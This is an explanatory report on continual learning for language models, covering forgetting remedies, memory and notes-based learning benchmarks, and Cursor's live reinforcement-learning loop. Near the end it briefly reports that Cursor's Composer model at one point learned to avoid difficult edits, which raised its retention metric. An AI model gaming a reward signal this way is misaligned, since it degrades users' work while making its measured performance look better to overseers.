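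This simplification causes errors in the bakery example, where both weights mattered equally on Monday. If λΩ is 1 for each, the best compromise is b = 2.5 and c = 2, which is wrong by half a kilo on both days. The correct solution raises b and lowers c, which together leave Monday's prediction unchanged, but the penalty applies to each change separately. A larger λ reduces the error on Monday but increases it on Tuesday.

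For a model with 70 billion weights, the old values and the importance scores would take another 280 GB of memory at two bytes each, on top of the 1,120 GB that training already needs. The developer also has to calculate the scores while it still has the old data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, find that researchers rarely use such penalties on their own when they fine-tune large models. Besides the extra memory and computation, they note that adapters already limit how much can change. They also doubt that the same weights stay important from one task to the next, since many different settings of a large network's weights work about equally well.

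Another approach is to freeze the old weights and train separate modules. Adapters do this, as does LLaMA Pro, which inserts whole new layers into a model and trains only those. Removing the module restores the original model exactly. But the number of modules grows with the number of tasks, and the system has to choose the right one for each request. Isolated modules also can't easily share what they learn. Chen, Sun and colleagues report that developers seldom use modules for continued pretraining, because training new ones on trillions of tokens is expensive, and they call replay of 5% to 15% a strong baseline for it.

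### Updating a few weights at a time

In an ordinary network layer, nearly every weight contributes to every token. A memory layer instead has a large table of slots, and each token reads only the few that match it best. Training can therefore change a small part of the network that other inputs rarely use.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, put a memory layer with a million slots into a model with 1.3 billion weights. For each batch of new data, their software counts how often the batch reads each slot. It then gives slot i a score:

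score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is the number of times the new batch reads the slot, N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pretraining text (1,000 in the main experiments), and n(i) is the number of those batches that read the slot. A slot that every ordinary batch reads scores zero, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. Training updates only the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else. Updating 500 slots of 1,024 numbers each changes about 0.05% of the values in the table.

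"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" describes an experiment in which a model was taught 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, with a batch of paraphrases for each. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, then fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse updates, which change only some of the memory-layer slots that a batch reads. Sparse updates taught the model at least as many of the new facts as the other two methods. The model forgot more when every slot that a batch read was updated, so the choice of slots matters as well as the memory layer.

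Two details make the comparison less clear-cut. The ordinary model started at only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions, so the large percentage losses are small in absolute terms. Lin and colleagues also used different optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. They used plain gradient descent for their own method, which worked best with it, and a variant of Adam for the others. When they tried plain gradient descent with LoRA, one run's score fell to about 0.09, a loss of roughly a third, though it learned fewer of the new facts. Sparse updates still did better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline comparison.

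The method also needs memory layers, which most existing models lack. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, an already trained open model with half a billion weights. They replaced three of its ordinary layers with memory layers and trained these on general conversations to repair the damage. They then trained the model on 1,000 trivia questions. It learned quickly and lost little on other tests, while full fine-tuning made it worse at school-level mathematics problems. But the comparison starts after the repair, so it doesn't count any abilities the model lost with the three layers. The fully fine-tuned model also learned little of the new material in the steps allowed, which makes it a weak baseline.

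Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a search tool could handle facts like these without changing the weights. They hope that sparse updates will eventually help with skills such as coding, where the right lesson is harder to look up, but they didn't test this.

### Learning from the model's own answers

The kind of training also affects how much a model forgets. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers that someone else supplies, while reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just produced. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) compared the two methods at similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning consistently did less damage to old abilities.

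They explain this by how far each method moves the model from its original behaviour, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_old(y) log[p_old(y) / p_new(y)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities before and after training. Suppose a question has two correct phrasings. The original model gives the first with probability 70%, the second with 20%, and a wrong answer with 10%. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct phrasings, so it might end at 77%, 22% and 1%. Supervised examples that all use the second phrasing might lead to 4%, 95% and 1%. Both models are now right 99% of the time, but the supervised model has changed much more than it needed to, with a KL divergence of about 1.92, compared with 0.14 for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

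The training algorithm seems to matter less than the answers the model trains on. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, they got the same balance between new learning and forgetting as with reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting after supervised training on such answers.

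The two papers disagree about how well KL divergence predicts the damage. In the experiments in Shenfeld and colleagues' *RL's Razor*, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Retaining by Doing* reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which means KL divergence explained about 27% of the variation. Its KL estimates came from only 100 examples each, and the noise may have weakened the relationship. But *Retaining by Doing* also describes the evidence in *RL's Razor* as coming mostly from synthetic tasks. The finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting has better support than the proposed law behind it.

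This helps more with skills than with facts. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model already sometimes produces. A model that has never seen a new supplier's phone number is very unlikely to guess it, however many attempts it gets.

### When a network stops learning

Besides forgetting what it knows, a network can become worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 by training networks on long sequences of tasks. With standard methods, the networks learned later tasks less and less well, until they did no better than a shallow network. The team prevented this by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values.

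Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forget Forgetting* that this becomes the main difficulty once a developer can store plenty of old data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, introducing ten classes at a time. With 20 stored pictures per class, or 4% of the data, plain replay reached 48.6% accuracy, while FOSTER, a more elaborate method that enlarges the network, reached 66.2%. With 400 per class, most of that gap disappeared. Plain replay reached 75.7% and FOSTER 77.3%, but FOSTER took four to five times as long to train.

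But as the store of old pictures grew, the networks became less accurate on each new group of classes. Overall accuracy still rose because they forgot much less. Cho and colleagues suggest that training on mostly old data keeps the weights close to where they were. They tried a partial reset early in each new task, moving the 80% of weights with the weakest training signals halfway back to their earlier values. They then averaged the weights over the rest of the training. With 400 stored pictures per class, this raised accuracy to 77.7%, compared with 78.9% for retraining from scratch on the same data.

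Part of the effect may be dilution, a different problem from the one Dohare and colleagues found. If a developer keeps all the data from nine earlier tasks of equal size, the tenth task makes up only a tenth of the training data. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because networks that started each task from random weights reached a lower training loss on the full data than networks that kept their weights from the previous task.

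The evidence is weaker for language models. Cho and colleagues also tested a Llama 3.2 model on eight tasks in a row, where their method beat several ways of merging separately trained models. This supports their method more than their diagnosis. Ibrahim and colleagues found that earlier training still helped, at least after one large update. Their model already trained on the Pile learned German better than a new model did from the same 200 billion tokens, with a loss of 1.11 against 1.17.

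### How far the remedies have been tested

Some researchers now regard forgetting as a drawback to manage. At a seminar in October 2025, Christopher Kanan argued that developers should aim for the most retained and new ability per unit of computation, rather than the least forgetting. Antonio Carta called his talk "The Myth of Catastrophic Forgetting". But Joost van de Weijer showed that even very small updates to image generators caused forgetting elsewhere in the model. The seminar report, *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era* by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, leaves open when a larger model is enough to prevent forgetting and when it needs a special method.

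The experiments on language models support different parts of the claim:

| Experiment | Weights in the model | Successive updates | Old data replayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, new English dataset | 405 million and 10 billion | 1 | Yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, German | 405 million | 1 | Yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, more of the same dataset | 405 million | 2 | No |
| Lin and colleagues, trivia facts | 1.3 billion | 1,000 very small ones | No |
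| Goyal and colleagues, trivia questions | 0.5 billion | 1 small dataset | No |

For a large offline update with access to the old data, forgetting does look like an engineering problem. Developers have used the same approach at larger scales than those in the table. Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek continued training its DeepSeek-V2 model on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. The model became much better at coding and kept most of its general language ability. Chen, Sun and colleagues describe a project that continued training the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on Chinese and improved its performance in the original language too.

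There is much less evidence on repeated updates. Ibrahim and colleagues ran only one test with more than one update, and it used three portions of the same dataset, so the model never had to adapt to a new kind of text. Lin and colleagues ran 1,000 updates, but each taught a single fact, and the model still lost 11% of its score on other questions. If the model lost another 11% of its remaining score with every further thousand facts, it would have about 31% of its original score after ten thousand. The loss might level off well before then, but their experiment is too short to tell.

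Developers also need to know what a model has forgotten before they can fix it. Kanan and colleagues report that a thorough evaluation can cost more than the fine-tuning, and that even large benchmarks cover only a small part of what a foundation model can do. A developer who releases a new version every few months can spread that cost over a large update, but one who changes the weights after every conversation would have to rely on much cheaper tests, which could miss a loss like the one on MMLU.

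Learning from a single correction is the hardest case because the new data are few and narrow, there is little time to test the result, and full fine-tuning did the most damage in this setting. Kanan and colleagues see promise in keeping new information in the model's context at first, where it can't overwrite anything, and training it into the weights later in larger batches.

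## Can a model with fixed weights learn enough from context and notes?

A model that learned only from context would never suffer catastrophic forgetting. If models could learn everything users need from context, developers would have little reason to update the weights between releases. Researchers disagree about whether they can, and several experiments from 2026 test parts of the question.

### Patel's argument and Lambert's reply

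In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argues that models with fixed weights can't do most white-collar jobs because they don't improve on the job. He claims that human workers are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that a failure to learn on the job is what holds models back in most work. At the time, AI agents (models that a harness lets use tools over many steps) did worse at programming than people who had only three hours, which is hardly enough time to learn much on the job.

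Patel next claims that users can teach a fixed model only by writing instructions. He compares this to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and gives the next student written notes on what went wrong. Nobody will learn to play Charlie Parker by reading the notes, however good they become. The analogy works best for skills that people can't put into words, and is weaker for office work, where a colleague could write down many of the rules. A language model may also get more out of a page of notes than a saxophone student does.

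Patel concedes that models improve within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad, but they get better after he has rewritten those paragraphs himself. The model loses this understanding of his style when the session ends. A summary can preserve some of it, but Patel found that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code often reversed an optimization he had worked out with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the optimization. He concludes that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

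Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, thinks no special method of continual learning is necessary. Transformer quotes him as writing that if developers keep scaling their systems, "we'll get something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Greenblatt also considers it plausible that better continual learning will build on in-context learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models at about their current level would transform the economy even if they never learned continually.

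Mowshowitz's point about how much continual learning matters is hard to test in advance. Researchers can test Lambert's more easily by giving a model a series of related tasks, keeping its weights fixed, and checking whether the earlier tasks make it better at the later ones.

### Learning by rewriting text

A fixed model's answer y depends on its weights w, the task x and any other text m in its context:

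y = f(w, x, m)

Notes, retrieval and similar methods change only m, after each task:

m ← U(m, x, y, r)

Here r is the feedback, such as an error message or a customer's complaint, and U is the procedure that updates the text. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes this as optimizing the text instead of the weights. People can read m, correct it or give it to a different model, all of which is much harder with weights.

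The simplest method is to put each new task into the same context window after the earlier ones and rely on in-context learning. Nothing is lost until the window is full. At 150 words a minute, an eight-hour day of conversation comes to about 72,000 words, or nearly 100,000 tokens, so a window of 1 million tokens would hold about two working weeks. Llama 3.1 70B needs 160 kilobytes of cache per token, so filling a window of that size would take 160 GB for a single user, the memory of two H100s.

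Other procedures keep less. In compaction, the model summarizes a long context and continues from the summary. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites an experiment in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some of the rules the model was supposed to follow. In retrieval, the harness puts only the most relevant documents or past episodes into the context. The model can also keep its own notes and revise them as it works.

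A skill file is a note on how to do something, with instructions and sometimes working code, that the harness loads when a suitable task comes up. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, built up a library of programs in this way. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, also counts a harness's summaries, files, code and tool protocols as memory. If the model can edit these, the harness itself improves with use. *ENGRAM* (2026), a method for deciding when stored experience should move into the weights, gives the example of MemSkill, which refines its own routines for handling memory.

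All of these stores can get worse as they grow. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists as problems irrelevant retrievals, polluted memories and old lessons that do harm when the tasks change. If the baker from the first section switches to a supplier that uses pounds, her note about kilograms will start causing mistakes instead of preventing them.

### Full history against memory systems

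*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tested 12 combinations of models and memory methods on sequences of related tasks in six domains: software engineering, radio-spectrum monitoring, disease studies, database queries, sales forecasting and poker.

In the database domain, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar collection of Amazon product reviews. The table names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

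A strong model might do well on the thirtieth question without having learned anything from the first 29. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system both with its history and without it. The gain on task t is the difference in reward:

g_t = r_t(with history) − r_t(without history)

To compare domains with different scoring, they divided the average gain by the largest gain that was still possible:

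normalized gain = (r̄_with − r̄_without) / (r_max − r̄_without)

Suppose an agent uses nine of its 15 queries without its history, saving 40% of the budget, and six with its history, saving 60%. If the maximum saving were 100%, the agent would have gained 20 of a possible 60 percentage points, a normalized gain of 33%.

The best system simply kept the full history in the context of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its normalized gain was 25.4%. ACE, a more elaborate system that updates a "playbook" of lessons after each task, gained 8.6% and cost twice as much. But Asawa and colleagues ran ACE only with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so this comparison mixes the effect of the memory method with the effect of the model. The fairer comparison is between methods that use the same model:

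| Model and method | Gain, June 2026 | Gain, November 2026 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 (retrieves short memories) | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex (compacts a long conversation) | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE | 8.6% | 7.7% | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30.4 |
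| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code (compacts a long conversation) | 23.9% | 24.1% | $38.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 18.2% | 18.2% | $31.5 |

The November figures come from the leaderboard on *Continual Learning Bench*, a page by Snorkel AI, which runs the benchmark with university researchers. The costs are almost the same as in June, so the gains probably changed because of the scoring rather than new runs. The leaderboard still covered the same 12 systems, none of which used the newer models in later tests of learning.

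With GPT-5.4, the full history gained more than twice as much as ACE for less than a third of the cost. But Mem0 matched the full history in June and was slightly ahead in November, and the June figure for the full history has a margin of error of about ±9 points. The results are evidence against ACE and probably against notepads, but they don't show that a plain history beats every memory system. The sequences are also short, at 12 to 120 tasks, which favours keeping the full history. Memory systems can help more when the history no longer fits in the context window.

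Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over more useful knowledge to a new variant of a task than any other system, although it then adapted less well to new information. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, carried over almost nothing. Most of their gains came from repeated exposure to the same variant.

The best system improved clearly in sales forecasting and spectrum monitoring, but hardly at all in software engineering, poker or the disease studies. Experts had judged the pattern in the disease studies to be learnable, but no system found it, apparently because spurious correlations misled them all. In the database tasks, agents often kept wrong conclusions they had drawn from the early questions, despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

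### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes EBR-bench, a test of whether an agent gets better at a game by playing it repeatedly. Epoch, a research organization that tracks AI progress, chose the board game Earthborne Rangers because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training. An experienced player needs two to four hours to play the part Epoch uses. The agents had the rules, a map and a card database, and could keep notes between games. Epoch told them that only the final fifth of their games would count.

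In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played up to 30 times without improving. All three stayed far below an expert, who had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

Much of the gap came from the models' tactical mistake of taking too much damage. Damage, called fatigue in this game, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards to fatigue per round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards per round, which allows about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than eight rounds, and 30 games of practice didn't fix this. They also experimented very little with different decks, even though the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest.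 Each model used a single one of the 32 basic deck types in at least half of its practice games.

Epoch then gave the agents a strategy guide with an experienced player's advice. The guide added just 2 to 3.5 objectives, which suggests that writing poor notes wasn't the agents' only problem. This fits Patel's saxophone analogy, since the agents had good instructions and still played badly. But scores rose by more when Epoch later wrote a better guide with specific steps. The first guide was therefore part of the problem, and a model's failure to use one set of notes doesn't show that it can't learn from notes.

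The early results also came from only one to three runs per model. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a more careful test that Epoch has since adopted. It compares an agent that gets ten games with one that gets only two and must do well immediately, and scores each on the better of its last two games. At the end of July, agents with ten games did the same as or worse than agents with two. By October, Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other frontier models achieved two or three more. The weights were the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from notes and summaries.

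It didn't last long. Epoch also tried 18 games per run, but stopped paying for the additional games after finding that they made little difference.

Changes to the harness could matter as much as practice. GPT-5.5 scored about 13 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when the harness compacted its context at 250,000 tokens than when it waited until the window was nearly full. Claude Fable 5 scored about 12 points lower with the earlier compaction. In an outside audit, Generality Labs found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. It suggested making the agents reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it considers reorganizing notes part of the ability it wants to measure, but it accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't show the most that models could learn.

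The original version of the test then proved too easy for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to the October 7 update summarized on the Epoch AI staff page of Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's developers. The card bypasses much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult, so Epoch banned it. The ban made little difference in tests of several other models. Earlier models had used the card without finding its full potential, and the best player in Epoch's study of human learners had relied on it too.

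Finding the trick is good play, but it may not be evidence of learning from practice. Astra could have worked it out from the card database before its first game and still earned the same perfect score. Comparing performance after two games and after ten would be more informative. Epoch now reports that frontier models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best, so the July conclusion that they play far below people is out of date. It is less clear how much of their performance comes from practice.

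### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed group, appeared in the same month as EBR-bench and seems to contradict it. ByteDance analysed about 38,000 hours of agents working on 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, office work, mathematical proof and games, and found that performance rose along a smooth, predictable curve. In the main experiment, each agent worked on a task for 12 hours. Agents could test their work locally and submit it to a separate judge, which ran hidden tests and returned feedback.

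Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed what ByteDance calls a log-sigmoid curve:

S(t) = S_max / [1 + (t_mid / t)^β]

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that score, and β sets how steeply the score rises. The values S_max = 55, t_mid = 0.82 hours and β = 1 roughly match Opus 4.8's results, but they are not ByteDance's own fit. With these values, the formula gives 39.0 points after two hours, 45.6 after four and 51.5 after 12, while the model averaged 39.0, 45.7 and 51.3. Another 12 hours would add less than two points by this formula.

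ByteDance derives the curve from a model of how agents make progress. Points already earned help to unlock others, so progress is slow at first, and it slows again when few points remain. If x is the share of the available points that the agent has earned:

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Solving this equation gives the log-sigmoid. The curve fits the averages with an R² of 0.998, but this is weaker support for the theory than it sounds, because a best score can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps. Other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid.

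A best score can also rise through luck, because more attempts give more chances of a good one. ByteDance tested this by running Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks for 12 hours each, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1, so luck doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the continuous runs also kept the agent's working files, so it could have scored higher by building on its earlier work, without learning anything that would help with another task.

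This is why the two benchmarks' results can both be right, even though both tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In *EdgeBench*, an agent's program or proof stays in its workspace, and a failed experiment can't lower its best score. In one task, reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal from detector data, an agent's best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of its 224 submissions raised it by at least 0.1 points. In EBR-bench, every game starts from the beginning, so an agent can do better only if its lessons from earlier games carry over to new ones, and it has to apply them in the final games.

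In ByteDance's experiments, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a context window of 1 million tokens than with one of 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after 12. The agent had access to the files in its workspace with either window, so the files didn't fully replace what it could keep in its context.

ByteDance also measured how much different models improved in two hours on 18 tasks, chosen because the models' first attempts scored about the same. GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). Across the leading models, the two-hour gain doubled about every three months. Each of these models has different weights, so the faster learning came from better training before release, not from use.

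### New games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of learning something unfamiliar. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when the harness let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. In a second harness, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long histories, it scored 98.6% at the same reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one. At the "low" setting, it scored 17.5% with notes alone and 98.0% with the fuller memory. The same weights can therefore appear to learn badly or almost perfectly, depending on what the harness preserves.

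Astra also needed little experience. With the fuller memory, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize based the comparison on about 500 members of the public and took the median from those who completed each level.

In another harness, Astra could write and run code, and it built a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. It was improving its own harness within a single game. The people in ARC Prize's comparison had no such tools, so the result reflects both the model and its software.

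These results contradict Patel's claim that users are stuck with a model's abilities "out of the box", at least for rules that an agent can discover by experiment. The games are a narrow case, though. ARC Prize notes that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. An action therefore has the same effect every time, whereas an employee who tries a new approach with a customer may get a good result for unrelated reasons. The scores also don't measure whether an agent would still play a game well after learning a hundred others.

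### Feedback from ordinary work

Businesses get most of their feedback after the work is done, when a customer complains or a colleague corrects a mistake. Tablan and two colleagues tested whether an agent with fixed weights can learn from such feedback. They used the banking tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers and has to find the relevant rules in about 700 policy documents. All three work for The Memory Company, which develops the memory system used in the experiment, so they have an interest in the outcome. They have released their data and software.

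Each of the 97 tasks came up four times. After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" and saved it in the memory. In one condition, it knew only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The success rates over all four attempts were:

| Feedback after the conversation | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
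|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Success or failure | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Success or failure, plus the correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 39.7% |

Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks without memory. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, but only five with the bare verdict. The verdict mostly helped the agent repeat solutions it had already found, while a correction could supply a new one.

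Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent did more than store answers and look them up when a task recurred. They note that the simulated customer behaved a little differently each time, so the agent had to recognize the situation, and that a second model could use the same rules. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of the tasks with rules that Sonnet 5 had written, compared with 17.0% when it had to build up its own. Sonnet 5 also improved with Mistral's rules, from 24.8% to 31.4%. A company could therefore keep its agent's rules when it changes models, which it can't do with an adapter.

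But the lessons seem to have helped only when the same task returned. The agent attempted every task once before repeating any, so it began most of them with rules it had stored from other tasks. On these first attempts, Mistral Large with corrections solved nine of the 97 tasks and the agent without memory solved six, a difference small enough to be chance. Tablan and colleagues suggest that little carried over because the tasks have little in common. Their experiment shows that an agent can handle a situation better when it recurs, but not that it gets better at banking tasks in general. The feedback was also always correct, which a bank couldn't expect of its customers.

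*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) compares text with weights more directly, in a small experiment where a robot arm reaches for a target. Giving a fixed model access to lessons and images from past attempts raised its success rate by 34 percentage points. Training an adapter to imitate a model that had used those memories raised the success rate by one point over a control, which could easily be chance. In this experiment, retrieval helped much more than a simple attempt to put the same experience into the weights, though Tu considers the training test too small to rule out a real benefit.

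### Which kinds of learning context can supply

Context can give a model facts, preferences, the rules of an unfamiliar environment and procedures for recurring situations. It can also let the model keep improving a single piece of work for hours. For these purposes, Patel's claim that users can't teach a fixed model is too strong. Most of what the agents learned fit easily into a few lines of text or a short program, and they usually got quick, clear feedback on whether it worked.

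The evidence is mixed on whether a model can learn a skill this way and apply it to a new instance of the same problem. Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice at Earthborne Rangers, but Epoch's longer runs suggest that the benefit of more games soon fades. In Continual Learning Bench, the best system captured only about a quarter of the possible gain, and no system found the pattern in the noisy disease data. Finding such a pattern requires an agent to give up a plausible explanation when later evidence goes against it, which a longer history doesn't ensure.

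Nobody has tested whether an agent can keep improving for as long as an employee does. ByteDance's longest runs, which covered two models and 18 tasks, lasted 72 hours. A new employee works about 1,000 hours in the first six months. Over 1,000 hours, an agent's notes would far outgrow its context window, and it would have to decide repeatedly what to keep.

The kind of learning in Patel's own example is also largely untested. His editors learned what his audience enjoys, partly by noticing small things that nobody had told them. Nearly all the experiments here score an agent against fixed answers or rules, because researchers need reproducible scores. The office tasks in *EdgeBench* come closest to the editors' work, with detailed grading criteria and several rounds of feedback, but someone still had to write the criteria in advance.

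Lambert can point to rapid improvement in the results. Epoch measured no benefit from practice in July 2026 and a clear one in October, though the basic method of keeping notes hadn't changed. But the improvement came with new models, so developers had to change the weights to make agents better at learning with fixed weights. A customer whose current model can't learn a job from context still has to wait for the next release.

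## What changes when a new version is released every few hours or weeks?

Releasing new versions more often is the smallest departure from the present pattern, because the weights stay fixed between releases. The code-editor company Cursor has taken this furthest and has published a fairly detailed account of its method.

### Cursor's two loops

Cursor Tab is a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and the programmer can press Tab to accept its suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor gets free feedback on the model each time a programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion.

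Cursor turns these judgements into rewards. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is therefore worth showing, and one with a 10% chance isn't. (The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions.) To raise the average reward J, Cursor uses a policy gradient:

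∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a)]

Here, s is the state of the code, a is the action (a particular suggestion, or none), π is the probability the model gives to that action, and R is the reward. As in other reinforcement learning, the update makes high-reward actions more likely.

The formula holds only for on-policy data. Once Cursor updates the weights, all its records come from an older version, so it has to deploy the new version to collect more on-policy data. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

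The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one and reject 49 instead of 70. Fewer unwanted suggestions help programmers concentrate, but this suggests that the model mainly learned when to show nothing. Jain compares the new model only with the previous one. A model trained offline on the same records might have done as well, so the figures don't isolate the benefit of quick updates.

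Composer, Cursor's larger model, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described its loop in March 2026:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Cursor's software converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. A training step uses the rewards to adjust the weights.
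4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint for lost abilities, partly on CursorBench, its own set of programming tasks.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, the updates to Composer 1.5 had these effects:

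| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (the delay before a response) | −10.3% |

These figures come from the company, which gave no margins of error or number of checkpoints, so outsiders can't work out how much one five-hour cycle adds. The first measure would also improve if the model avoided difficult edits, which Composer learned to do at one point.

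### What the quick loop can't do

Distributing new weights quickly is manageable. In Sequoia Capital's spring 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains how his company moves a model of about one terabyte between data centres. A reinforcement-learning step leaves many weights unchanged, so the system sends only the compressed differences, which can be about 20 times smaller than the model. The transfer usually takes less than a minute, and the servers pause for about 30 seconds to swap the weights.

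Learning from live users is harder than learning in simulation. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, calls the process "pretty inefficient". GPUs stand idle while Cursor waits for fresh data, and each request produces only one attempt. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. If 15 of 16 attempts succeed, the task was easy, and another success teaches the model little. If only one succeeds, that attempt is worth reinforcing. These cases can't be distinguished from a single attempt at a real user's request, so training needs very large batches to average out the noise.

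Live training also needs a model that people already want to use, because it depends on their feedback. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor continued pretraining it on code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated programming sessions, and only afterward trained it on feedback from live users. Most of the model's knowledge therefore still comes from offline training. Everyone on the same checkpoint shares the same weights, though Cursor is exploring separate versions for particular organizations.

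Cassano said on the podcast that Cursor was still releasing live updates every few hours and working to shorten the interval. Later accounts of Composer focus on simulation. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and gave it written hints about its mistakes. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* describes the company's next model as a conventional large project, trained from scratch with ten to twenty times as much computation as earlier Cursor models. Cursor still makes large releases and uses live updates to improve the model between them.

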